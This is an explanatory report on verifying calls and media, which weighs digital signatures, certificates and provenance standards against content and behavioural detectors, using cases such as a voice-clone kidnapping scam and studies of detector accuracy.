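# Authenticating legitimate calls, media and AI agents instead of detecting fakes

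## What a recipient can check about a message

Software can now imitate a person's voice, face or writing style well enough to fool people who know that person. A message's recipient is whoever has to decide how to treat it, such as a person answering the phone, a phone company, a social media platform or a website. Recipients have two broad ways to deal with imitation. Detection means judging whether a message is synthetic or fraudulent from its content or the sender's behaviour, without the sender's help. Authentication of the legitimate, also called the allowlist approach, means that honest senders prove something about themselves or their content, and recipients favour messages that come with proof. Engineers have built authentication systems for phone calls, for images, audio and video, and recently for AI agents, which are programs that browse, buy and write on someone's behalf.

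*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, answered from an unknown number one morning in May. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had her 37-year-old daughter, then played a few seconds of what sounded like the daughter sobbing and apologising. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours. She wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations and went to the grocery store where he had promised to release her daughter. Finding nobody there, she rang her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

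### Separate questions, separate answers

"Is this call real?" bundles together at least seven questions, and a recipient who settles one of them has not settled the rest.

Two of the checks concern identity. The first is whether the call really comes from the number on the screen, and the second is who controls that number. A thief who has stolen the daughter's phone can call from her real number, and the daughter may call from a stranger's number if her own battery is dead. The number that Del Mastro saw may have been genuine but belonged to a criminal.

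Content has integrity if nobody has altered it since its maker finished it. An unaltered file can still contain a voice that a scammer cloned, and a photograph can still be honest after a newspaper crops it.

A recipient can also check a message's origin, meaning what produced the content, and in particular whether an AI system did. This is a different question from whether the message is fraudulent, though people often treat the two as the same. A patient who has lost her voice may speak honestly through a clone of it, and even a perfect test for AI would miss most fraud, because most fraudsters don't use AI. In a Gallup survey that Arshad cites, 12% of the scams that people reported involved AI or a deepfake, though victims don't always notice when one does. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) cites FBI figures showing that AI-related scams accounted for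 $893 million of the nearly $21 billion lost to cyber-enabled crime in 2025.

Checking a file's provenance, the record of its source and history, is separate from checking whether its content is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of ways to establish where media come from, that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true". For example, a camera can accurately record a man who is mistaken or lying.

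A recipient can't tell whether a sender is honest just by checking whether the message is true. If a swindler convinces a daughter that she owes a fine, and she calls her mother for the money, she is honest but her story is false. A scammer may open with true details from a family's social media pages.

The last thing to check is authorisation, which is whether this sender may do, or ask for, this particular thing. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, after a video call with deepfakes of several colleagues and the chief financial officer of Arup, a British engineering firm. The worker had at first suspected phishing, but dropped the suspicion because the faces and voices were familiar. Even if the chief financial officer had been real, recognising a face would not have shown whether the company's rules allowed one officer to order a payment of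 that size on a video call.

A voice clone may closely resemble the person it copies and still strike many listeners as artificial, so listeners can get one of these questions right and another wrong. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial tool and tested identity and origin separately. One group of 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. For pairs of different people with similar voices, the median listener answered "same" only 11% of the time. A second group of 300 heard single clips, judged whether each was real or AI-generated, and correctly identified about 61% of the clones.

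None of this involved voices that the listeners knew. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing when the listener knows the speaker well. That seems plausible for a calm conversation, but knowing the speaker did not help Del Mastro, who heard a few seconds of panic.

The usual advice is to authenticate the caller instead of judging the voice. In *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, tells people to hang up and call the relative on a number they already know, ask something only the real person could answer, or check with someone else in the family. Arshad's article recommends a code word. Each check has a weakness. Calling back only confirms who answers at the known number, and a code word only confirms that the speaker knows it, so anyone who overhears it can use it later.

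### Signatures, certificates and trust lists

A digital signature avoids the code word's weakness because the sender can prove they hold a secret without revealing it. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's standard, sets out the procedure, which usually works as follows.

1. The signer generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays secret. Anyone may have the public key.
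2. The signer's software runs the message through a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short value of fixed length, the digest.
3. From the digest and the private key the software computes the signature, and sends it along with the message.
4. The recipient's software computes a fresh digest from the message it received, and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

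Starling Lab's *Authenticated Attributes* (2024) compares the digest to the numbered plastic seal on a truck's cargo. The shipper records the number, the receiver compares it on arrival, and a mismatch means that somebody may have opened the truck. The digest is a somewhat stronger check than a seal number because it depends on the content itself, so changing one pixel of a photograph changes its digest. The signature is like a branded seal that only one party can stamp and nobody can move to another document.

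A valid signature proves only that the holder of a certain private key signed these bytes. The holder may be the rightful owner, an employee, or a thief who copied the key, and the message may be false. The signature also doesn't prove when the message was signed or for whom. If someone copies a signed message and sends it again next year, the signature will still be valid. The recipient can detect the reuse if the signed content includes a date or an addressee and they check it.

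A recipient learns even less from a failed check, only that the signature does not verify for these data with this key. NIST's standard warns against inferring anything from the failure about whether the data are correct. The cause might be a forger or a program that shrank the picture in transit.

There remains the matter of whose key it is. Anyone can generate a pair of keys, sign a letter and, in NIST's example, claim to be the President of the United States. The signature will check out perfectly. Ellison and Schneier (2000), in *Risks of PKI*, put the same problem in terms of e-mail: the recipient wants to know whether the keyholder is the person the recipient has in mind. (PKI is public-key infrastructure, the machinery for issuing, maintaining and cancelling certificates.)

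The standard way to show that a public key belongs to a given party is a certificate, which is a statement to that effect signed by a certification authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) specifies the format for the internet. It allows an authority to rely on a technical test that the applicant has the private key, or merely on the applicant's own assertion. Two certificates can therefore look identical to a recipient's software even if one was checked far more thoroughly than the other.

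The recipient must also check the authority's own signature with the authority's public key, and that key may need a certificate from a further authority. This chain of certificates ends at a trust list, a short list of authorities whose keys the recipient's software already holds. The software accepts a certificate only if it can follow a chain of signatures back to one of them. A recipient may also keep a list of individual signers. Somebody has to choose the entries on either list and keep them up to date. Young and colleagues want the operators of sites that check media to update their lists of trusted signers regularly, as security incidents come to light.

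Ellison and Schneier (2000) complain in *Ten Risks of PKI* that the cryptographic literature calls an authority "trusted" if it merely handles its own private keys well. Such an authority's certificate may be good enough for a micropayment but unfit for a million-dollar purchase order. Finding an authority on a list of trusted authorities therefore doesn't tell a recipient whether the sender is authorised, let alone honest.

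Each certificate also carries an expiry date, after which recipients should stop accepting it. If an employee leaves the company or a thief may have the private key before then, the authority has to revoke the certificate, or cancel it early. In the method Cooper and colleagues describe, the authority publishes a signed, dated list of the serial numbers it has cancelled, and the recipient's software checks the latest list for the certificate's number. New lists come out hourly, daily or weekly. With weekly lists, a stolen key may still pass for up to a week. Asking the authority's server about each certificate as it arrives shortens this delay, but the recipient must then trust the server that answers.

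Later standards apply these techniques to many kinds of signed statements, from a phone company's statement about a caller's number to a customer's permission for an AI agent to shop. A credential is any signed statement that a sender, file or agent presents to a recipient.

### Two kinds of error

Every check sometimes flags an honest message (a false positive) and sometimes misses a fake or fraudulent one (a false negative). In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners labeled about 33% of the real voices "AI-generated" and failed to give that label to about 39% of the clones.

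In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) got a worse result from a much smaller test, in which 22 people each judged 16 recordings. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The test was too small for the exact rates to mean much, but listeners clearly made both kinds of error. All 16 clips, including those read by humans, were openings of scam calls, so even a listener who identified every voice correctly would have learned nothing about which callers to believe.

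Accepting a fake message and rejecting a genuine one (a false positive) cause different harms. A mother who hangs up on every distressed caller will never wire money to a kidnapper, but she may one day hang up on her daughter. Some attackers aim to cause false positives. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. A politician could use one to discredit a genuine recording.

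Recipients who keep lists of senders face the same choice. A blocklist names senders to refuse and lets everyone else through, so it typically misses new scammers whom nobody has reported yet. An allowlist names senders to accept or favour, and everyone else meets some caution, such as a warning label, an extra question or outright refusal, so it typically hinders honest strangers. A phone that rings only for saved contacts would have spared Del Mastro her five hours, but it would also stay silent if her daughter called from a borrowed phone.

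### How far a signal should move the recipient

Few signals settle whether a message is honest. Most shift the odds, and a standard rule of probability gives the size of the shift:

odds that the message is honest, after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of honest messages that carry the signal divided by the share of fraudulent messages that do.

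Suppose a thousand people get calls from someone claiming to be their bank, and 800 of the calls are genuine. The odds that a call is genuine are then 4 to 1. Suppose also that 90% of the genuine calls carry a valid signature, and that 30% of the fraudulent ones do too, because some criminals have found a phone company willing to sign their calls. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3, so for a signed call the odds rise to 12 to 1. Counting gives the same answer, since 720 genuine calls and 60 fraudulent ones are signed.

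If the criminals improve until 90% of their calls are also signed, the ratio falls to 1 and the bank's customers can't use a signature to judge whether a caller is honest. The cryptography is as strong as before, and every signature still proves that the holder of a key signed those bytes.

The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If only one in 51 unexpected calls demanding an immediate wire transfer is honest, the odds that such a call is honest are 1 to 50. A signature with a ratio of 3 raises those odds to 3 to 50, so hanging up is still the sensible response.

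The same arithmetic applies to human listeners. In the results of Barrington and colleagues, listeners answered "real" for 67.4% of real voices and 39.2% of clones, so a "real" answer favours a real voice by a ratio of about 1.7. Someone who started at even odds and judged a voice to be real would end up about 63% sure that it was. That figure covers only the origin of the voice.

A recipient with two signals can multiply the odds that a message is genuine by both likelihood ratios, provided the signals don't tend to fail together. The daughter's number and a valid signature from her phone can fail together, because a thief who has stolen the phone and can unlock it has both.

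## The argument for authenticating the legitimate

Engineers proposed signing genuine pictures long before deepfakes existed. In *The trustworthy digital camera*, Friedman (1993), an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, described a camera that would let anyone check whether a picture had changed since it was taken. He saw the personal computer as the threat because, he wrote, it had made manipulation "incredibly easy to perform and increasingly difficult to detect". His patent application, *Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images* (1993), relied on the private and public keys of an ordinary digital signature.

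Within weeks, people on the Cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for cryptography enthusiasts, were arguing over the details. In *Signing pictures*, Wexelblat (1993) wanted a signature at every step from camera to viewer, and didn't think compression was a problem because it was another change that somebody could sign. IBM later sought a patent on its own signing camera, described in *Digital camera for authenticating a digital visual image* (Cromer, Dayan and colleagues, 2002).

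Generative AI has brought the idea back. UC Irvine's *Defeating Deepfakes at the Source* describes two systems from one research group. Vronicle (2022) records a verifiable history for phone videos, and ProvCam (2024) produces the proof inside the camera module. Gene Tsudik, a member of the group, advises engineers to "forget the arms race" with forgers and attest to what is not fake. Starling Lab, at Stanford, wants to shift the burden of proof so that people no longer assume a photo is real unless someone proves it fake. Some recent essays on online forums argue that viewers should distrust every picture that nobody has proved real. Young and colleagues at Microsoft call for "certifying reality itself". Microsoft co-founded C2PA, the industry coalition behind a standard for signed media histories.

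These proposals differ in detail, but the argument behind them has five steps.

1. Synthetic content will become hard or impossible to tell from real content.
2. A digital signature stays hard to forge however good the generators become.
3. Honest senders have a reason to cooperate with a signing scheme, and forgers do not.
4. Enough honest senders will sign for an unsigned message to stand out.
5. A valid credential therefore deserves more trust.

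A valid signature can be good evidence that a video is genuine even if few people sign. If 5% of genuine videos carry one and only 0.1% of fakes do, a genuine video is 50 times as likely as a fake to be signed, so a recipient has good reason to favour signed videos. Widespread signing matters for the harsher policy of treating unsigned videos with suspicion.

### The premises one at a time

There is an argument in principle that fakes will become indistinguishable. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) point out that a good enough generator can output exactly the same picture as a camera, and no detector could then determine from the picture which of them made it. They also tested how close generators have come by giving them 3,000 images from Reddit to reproduce. A generator from 2022 failed on 1,116 of them, and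 generators from 2024 failed on only 55 to 79.

Still, most forgers don't copy existing photos, and detectors improve too. Young and colleagues guess that good proprietary detectors reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. But forgers do try, and they can switch to a generator the detector's makers have never seen. In tests by Hashmi and colleagues, the best available detector's accuracy fell from 99.5% on generators from 2022 to 76% on those from 2026. Researchers could settle whether detectors can keep up by repeating such tests with each new generator, including attempts at evasion. If accuracy levelled off well above chance, there would be less reason to build a worldwide signing system.

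Signatures don't have this problem because a forger needs the signer's private key, which a more convincing picture does nothing to reveal. Engineers may still have to replace a signature scheme if faster computers or new mathematics can break it. An attacker can also get a fake signed without breaking the scheme, by stealing a key, tampering with a camera, or pointing an intact signing camera at a screen that shows the fake. Ardalan Amiri Sani, who works with Tsudik, expects attackers to target the signing systems once these are available. ProvCam reduces the amount of software they can attack. *RealSeal* (2024) proposes adding depth, heat and motion sensors so that a camera can detect when it is filming a flat screen.

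None of this guarantees that the products people use are secure. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, concluded that the current specifications fail to achieve their claimed security goals. The useful measurement would be how hard it is for an outsider to get a valid signature onto a fake, and whether it gets easier as generators improve.

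The premise about incentives holds only in some cases. A news agency gains by signing its pictures because it wants people to believe them, while a forger gains nothing from an accurate record of how he made his. But some honest people have good reasons not to sign, such as a witness who films soldiers and fears being traced, and others can't because they don't own the right hardware. Once recipients favor signed material, forgers also have a strong reason to get signatures, and fraudsters on the phone network have already had their calls signed.

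Advocates can more easily answer the objection about witnesses who need anonymity than the one about fraudsters who obtain credentials. A credential can vouch for a device without naming its owner, and Young and colleagues treat identity as something a person may choose to include. Stopping fraudsters depends on certification authorities turning them away or revoking their certificates quickly. The share of fraudulent messages with valid signatures would help show whether this works, but only if it is measured once people already place some trust in signatures. Before then, a low share might only mean that forgers haven't tried to get valid signatures.

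The argument for authenticating legitimate content assumes that enough honest senders will sign it. Young and colleagues expect that most files will have no credential to check until C2PA is more common. Signatures also have to reach the recipient, and WhatsApp strips attached data by default, as Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) note in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They are still optimistic because "detection decays and provenance compounds", meaning that detectors lose value with each new generator, while signing gains value as more cameras and platforms support it. That is a forecast about companies' behaviour, and the later evidence on adoption bears on it. The argument is easier to defend on a smaller scale, since an insurer could ask its own customers for signed photos without waiting for the rest of the internet. In either case, the benefit depends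 on the share of genuine messages that arrive with their signatures intact, which may be far below the share of cameras that can sign.

Even if all of this works, a signed picture can mislead. Friedman conceded in 1993 that people would always be able to lie with a photograph, for instance through a false perspective or a misleading caption, and *RealSeal*'s extra sensors wouldn't catch a body double. The argument still holds because its conclusion is only that a signed picture deserves more trust, not complete trust. Someone who knows a picture came unaltered from a news agency's camera still has to ask whether the photographer staged the scene, but can stop asking whether an AI system drew it. How much more trust the picture deserves depends on the likelihood ratio in that setting, which advocates have to measure.

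### Signing the real and labelling the synthetic

Many of the new laws on AI media call for labeling AI output rather than authenticating legitimate media. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires companies that offer generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. People easily confuse the two policies because the same C2PA technology can carry a label that means "an AI tool made this" or a signature that means "this camera took this".

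Labeling synthetic content and authenticating genuine content depend on different people's cooperation. The company behind a generator has to label its output, and the person posting that output has to leave the label in place. Someone passing off an invented missile strike as news wants to remove the label, or can avoid it by using an open-weight generator, a model whose files anyone can download and run privately. A photographer who signs a genuine picture wants recipients to see the signature, and if a platform strips it from a copy, she still has the original.

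Reversal attacks can exploit these labels. Young and colleagues describe one in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph and lets the tool add its label. The label is accurate, but a website that displays only "AI-modified" will make the photograph look like a fake. To prevent this, they propose showing viewers where the edit is, along with a small copy of the original.

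Labels still help when the person posting isn't trying to deceive. Microsoft's researchers want companies to use signed histories for both real and synthetic media. California's AI Transparency Act, as Young and colleagues summarise it, requires makers of cameras and other recording devices to let users attach a record of origin to what they record. The rule applies to devices produced from 2028 for sale in the state.

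### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people whose misconduct really was recorded, because they can say the recording is fake. Chesney and Citron (2019) named this benefit the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*. Warning the public about deepfakes can increase it, because "a skeptical public will be primed to doubt the authenticity" of real evidence (Chesney and Citron, quoted in Jotwell).

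Politicians were dismissing real recordings as fake before the technology for faking them was any good. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, recall that Spain's foreign minister dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 as "fake photos", and that an American mayor called recordings of his own derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes". Experts had confirmed that the material was real. In court, such a claim can be useful even if the judges don't believe it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander who faces a video of himself giving an unlawful order and says that someone cloned the audio. His claim may delay the trial and force both sides into an expensive dispute between experts.

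A detector is weak evidence against someone who dismisses a real video as fake, because if it rates the video as probably real, that person's lawyers will point to its error rate. Young and colleagues describe a more cunning trick, in which someone uses a generator to make a close imitation of a real image, runs the imitation through a detector that correctly identifies it as synthetic, and uses that result to dispute the original. They also see a paradox in improving detectors, because people trust a more reliable detector more, so its remaining mistakes do more damage.

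They conclude that only a digital signature on the original file offers trustworthy protection against such claims. If prosecutors have one, the commander has to argue that somebody stole the key, tampered with the camera or staged the scene, and investigators can look into each of those. Starling Lab would add a timestamp. The person who made the video sends its digest to a service that publishes a dated record of it, so anyone can later confirm that the video existed by that date. If the date is before the dispute began, the other side can't have made up the video in response.

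Schiff and colleagues measured the dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a statement from the politician claiming that the story was false or the video a deepfake. These denials helped the politician when the scandal was reported in writing. In one experiment, 44% of those who read only the report said they would not support the politician, against 32% to 34% of those who also read the denial. In the experiment with the clearest question about belief, the denial reduced the share who thought the politician had made the remark from 44% to about 35%. Another experiment showed that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain.

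Video was much harder to deny. The politician gained in only one of four comparisons, when the claim blamed political opponents and came just after the 2022 elections. The evidence is reassuring but old. In the first experiment, 22% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, and by late 2022 that share had fallen to 8%.

A smaller experiment from early 2024 suggests the opposite. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 German speakers a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, and asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians averaged 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.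 The false claim also made participants more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the clip.

The comparison makes the lie look more effective than it is, however, because an apology admits the offence and nobody in the experiment saw a politician stay silent. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only 0.20 of the 1.22 points that the lie gained came from people doubting the video. The rest may have come more from how bad the apology sounded. So false claims can probably make some people doubt a genuine video, but the political benefit of that doubt looks modest so far. Neither team showed anyone a signed original, so only reasoning supports the claim that signatures would shrink the dividend. Adding a group that sees the same clip with a valid credential would test that claim.

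Chesney and Citron foresaw a market for alibi services, in which people record their whole lives so that they can disprove a fabricated video, and warned that this would destroy privacy. Tech Policy Press' *The ongoing fight to keep evidence intact* reports that the writer Zeynep Tufekci similarly warned about incentives for more surveillance. A camera that signs only what its owner chooses to film avoids that loss of privacy, but it can't prove where the owner was the rest of the time.

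### The people who won't take part

People who mean harm won't sign or label what they send, so someone has to examine it. Hashmi and colleagues write that "post-hoc detection remains the only viable defense" against content from open-source generators or from companies that don't cooperate. Young and colleagues are interested in signing, but they also call detectors the main line of defence against the malicious use of open-source models. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the research, describes detection as essential when only the content itself survives.

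During a conflict in the Middle East in June 2025, AI-generated videos of missile strikes spread across social media. Hashmi and colleagues report that the three most viral drew over 100 million views. When users asked Grok, the AI assistant on X, whether the clips were real, it gave wrong or contradictory answers about the same video, a fair example of how badly automated checking can fail. A platform that showed only signed videos would have hidden the fakes, but also any real footage from bystanders whose phones didn't sign it.

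Some fakes also harm people without deceiving anyone. A woman whose face has been edited into a pornographic video suffers even if every viewer knows it is fake, and signatures on her genuine photos do not help her. The platform has to find the video and take it down.

Advocates of signing can reply that authentication leaves examiners with less to check. A newsroom that can quickly accept signed footage from its own reporters has more time for a stranger's clip, and can use slow methods such as the one Hashmi and colleagues built, which takes about 12 seconds per image for each generator it checks. The time saved depends on how much honest material is signed. If only 5% is, the newsroom still has to examine the other 95%, along with nearly all the fakes. Tsudik's advice to forget the arms race makes sense for a camera designer, but a moderator still has to decide what to do with an unsigned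 video of a missile strike.

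## Detecting synthetic content and suspicious behaviour

A moderator can judge an unsigned video only by the video itself and the behaviour of the account that posted it. Detection software uses the same two kinds of evidence. Content detectors measure traces that AI generators leave in pictures, sound or text. Behavioural detectors measure what senders do, such as how many calls a phone number makes in an hour.

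### How content detectors work

Most detectors for images, video and voices are classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort things into categories. Developers collect thousands of real items and thousands of generated ones, and adjust a neural network until it scores the generated ones higher. They then choose a threshold, and the software flags anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items.

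*A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026) describes detectors that pick up unnatural patterns in a picture's fine detail, or the faint boundary where a swapped face meets the original head. One system, FakeCatcher, estimates blood flow from tiny changes in the colour of a face. Others compare a speaker's lip movements with the sound, or check whether the face and voice in a video belong to the same person.

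Developers don't normally tell the network which differences matter, so it may learn one that has nothing to do with forgery. If the fake clips in a collection happen to have shorter silences than the real ones, a network can score almost perfectly by measuring silence, but it will then fail on clips from other sources. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a similar problem with GenImage, a collection of millions of pictures, where differences in compression and resolution distorted the results. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

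Text gives a detector less to measure. Statistical tests run a passage through a language model, which assigns each word a probability given the words before it. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(word, given the earlier words))

If a language model gave every word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20. AI text tends to have low perplexity because the system that wrote it favoured likely words. A formulaic cover letter written by a person can too, which causes some false alarms. Commercial services such as GPTZero and Pangram instead train classifiers on human and AI writing.

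### How phone companies judge calling patterns

According to Built In's *How Do Phones Identify Potential Spam Calls?*, the "Scam Likely" label on an American mobile phone comes from software that has learned which call origins, durations and frequencies are suspicious, not from the caller's voice. AT&T, for example, looks for numbers that make many short calls to people on the National Do Not Call list. Its staff investigate these numbers before suspending them, because a school district that sends a recorded message to every parent can look much like a robocaller.

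Software can identify malicious callers from call records, without analysing what they say. *A Machine Learning Approach To Prevent Malicious Calls Over Telephony Networks* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) analysed 9 billion call records from users of TouchPal, a Chinese phone app that lets people tag calls as harassment or fraud. The researchers built 29 measures from the records, including the time of day and how many calls a number made and received. TouchPal's existing blocklist typically marked a number only after 30 to 100 tags. The new software could identify a malicious number after an average of 2.5 calls, while letting through at least 99.99% of benign ones. However, the researchers used the blocklist to judge which numbers were malicious, so scammers whom users never reported counted as benign.

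Call analytics can catch scammers who speak in their own voices, as most do. They do much worse when a scammer falsifies the number on the screen, because the software then checks the history of somebody else's number. *Robocalls* (2026), a study of 8.7 million calls to decoy numbers, describes such falsification as routine. American rules encourage phone companies to use the caller's signature in their analytics as well. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts New Safe Harbor Rules for Blocking Robocalls* (2020) explains that the FCC, the telecommunications regulator, shields companies from liability for mistaken blocking if they combine caller authentication with reasonable analytics.

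Estimates of how often call analytics wrongly flag legitimate calls vary widely. Commsrisk, a telecoms trade site, reports that the analytics company TNS put false positives at 0.2% of the calls it had rated, and that AT&T estimated its own rate at far below 1%. Encore, one of the businesses complaining about false alarms, said that in one study the tools labeled 45% of the calling numbers severe or high risk, although every recipient had agreed to the calls. These figures can all be accurate, because TNS counted calls of every kind, while Encore counted phone numbers used by businesses that call many people. TNS also relied on customer feedback, and customers who ignored a wrongly labeled call may never learn of the mistake.

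Under the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025), a company that uses analytics to block a call on an internet-protocol network must send back a specific code, so that the caller knows the call was blocked and can dispute it. The FCC declined to require such blocking.

Software can also check for signs of the scam itself. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) presents a system that scores a conversation for signs of fraud during the call. A similar system might have warned Del Mastro during her five hours, but the English tests used scripted dialogues and synthetic speech, without the interruptions and background noise of a real call. The system's developers recommend that a warning lead to a review instead of an automatic block.

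### The best case for detection

A detector works without cooperation from the sender, the sender's phone company or the maker of the AI tool. It can examine output from an open-weight model whose user has switched off any watermark (a signal hidden in the content itself), or a file after a platform has stripped its metadata. A platform can also benefit from a detector as soon as it installs one, even if no other company does.

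Detectors work on old material too. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme between 2020 and 2025. It flagged virtually none from the three years before applicants had ChatGPT. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that it flagged as mainly AI-written, although the programme prohibited this. A signing scheme that started today would provide no information about those essays. Even if the applicants had signed them at the time, the signatures would show only who submitted each essay, not who wrote it.

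Another advantage of behavioural detection is that it targets fraud directly instead of the use of AI. A phone company that looks for callers who make thousands of short calls to strangers doesn't need to know whether the voice is synthetic.

### Laboratory scores and material in circulation

Content detectors often score almost perfectly on the collections their developers trained them for, and worse on others. Researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. In a comparison that Erokhin and Komendantova reproduce, Xception, a widely used detector of fake faces, averaged 0.945 on material like its training data and 0.772 on other laboratory collections.

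The drop is larger for images that people share. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images from news reports, fact-checks and social media posts, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They included a fake only if a disclosure, an original photograph or a published investigation established that somebody had used AI. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes it catches and the share of genuine photographs it accepts. The ten specialised image detectors averaged 58%, where guessing would get 50%. One of them had averaged 95% on eight other collections but scored 61% on this one.

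General-purpose AI models that accept pictures did better, averaging 73%, partly because they can draw on information about events. Kimi K3 correctly flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames, and its explanation mentioned that the real sign had survived the wildfire. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with 79%. It flagged 60% of the fakes and under 2% of the photographs, so its "fake" verdicts are much stronger evidence than its "real" ones. A "fake" verdict was about 38 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine photograph, while a "real" verdict was only about 2.5 times as likely for a genuine photograph as for a fake. Even these results may overstate the models' ability, because some of the images may have been in their training data. The collection also leaves out any fake that nobody has exposed.

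von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, looked mainly at false alarms, using 9,115 ordinary smartphone photos. They tested twelve detectors from the research literature. When they set the thresholds using fakes from older generators, several detectors flagged no more than 11% of the real photos. When they reset the thresholds using modern AI images, the detectors flagged between 17% and 91%. None of the twelve exceeded an AUC of 0.624 on the modern images, and five did worse than chance. Most of the photos came from phones sold before 2018. Newer phones use neural networks to sharpen and combine exposures, which might make their pictures look even more like AI output to a detector, but this test couldn't show that.

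Video detectors also lose accuracy on real-world deepfakes. For *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected popular deepfakes from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. A detector with 99% accuracy on its usual benchmark reached 69% on these. Some of the errors came from things that ordinary users add to videos. Scrolling viewer comments, common on Chinese platforms, cut one detector's accuracy from 85% to 45%. Heavy skin smoothing raised the share of real faces that another detector flagged from 27% to 39%. Commercial products may do better than research software, but *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites a test on deepfakes from social media in 2024 in which no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

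Fakes are harder still to detect on phone calls. According to *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), phone networks narrow the range of frequencies, compress the sound and patch over lost data, which distorts the traces a voice detector needs. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026), Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz measured the effect of compression on a simple detector. Its equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the compression differed from what it had trained on. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a larger drop in performance with newer compression software that rebuilds speech with a neural network. Some voice generators contain the same component, so a real voice compressed this way may carry traces much like a clone's.

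The most realistic test of voice detectors comes from Microsoft. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) had 80 people play customers and fraudsters in calls to call-centre agents. The fraudsters chose their own voice generators. When set to flag 1% of genuine voices, the best system overall caught 88% of the clones fed straight into the phone and 76% of those played through a loudspeaker. These results are useful for a bank, but the calls were staged and voice generators have had more than a year to improve. Podonos, which compares voice detectors, has prepared phone-line versions of its 4,524 test clips, but it had published no results on them when *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) appeared in November.

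Text detectors have the lowest false-alarm rates on plain human writing. Besides the essays from before ChatGPT, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and got no false alarms. Neither result measures how many AI texts the detectors miss. Isley and colleagues expect their own count to be too low, because developers usually tune these tools to avoid accusing honest writers, even if that means missing more AI text.

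### What an alarm means when fakes are rare

Suppose a platform runs a detector on 100,000 items, of which 1% are fake. The detector correctly judges 95% of fakes and 95% of genuine items, which matches Young and colleagues' guess for known generators when nobody tries to evade detection.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |

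Only 950 of the detector's 5,900 alarms, or 16%, are correct. In a newsroom that examines only suspicious clips, half of them fake, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, which is the share of examined items that are fake.

Precision, the share of alarms that are right, therefore means little without the base rate. Young and colleagues cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult test collections. If a tool reached 70% precision on a collection that was half fake, only about 2% of its alarms would be right on the platform with 1% fakes.

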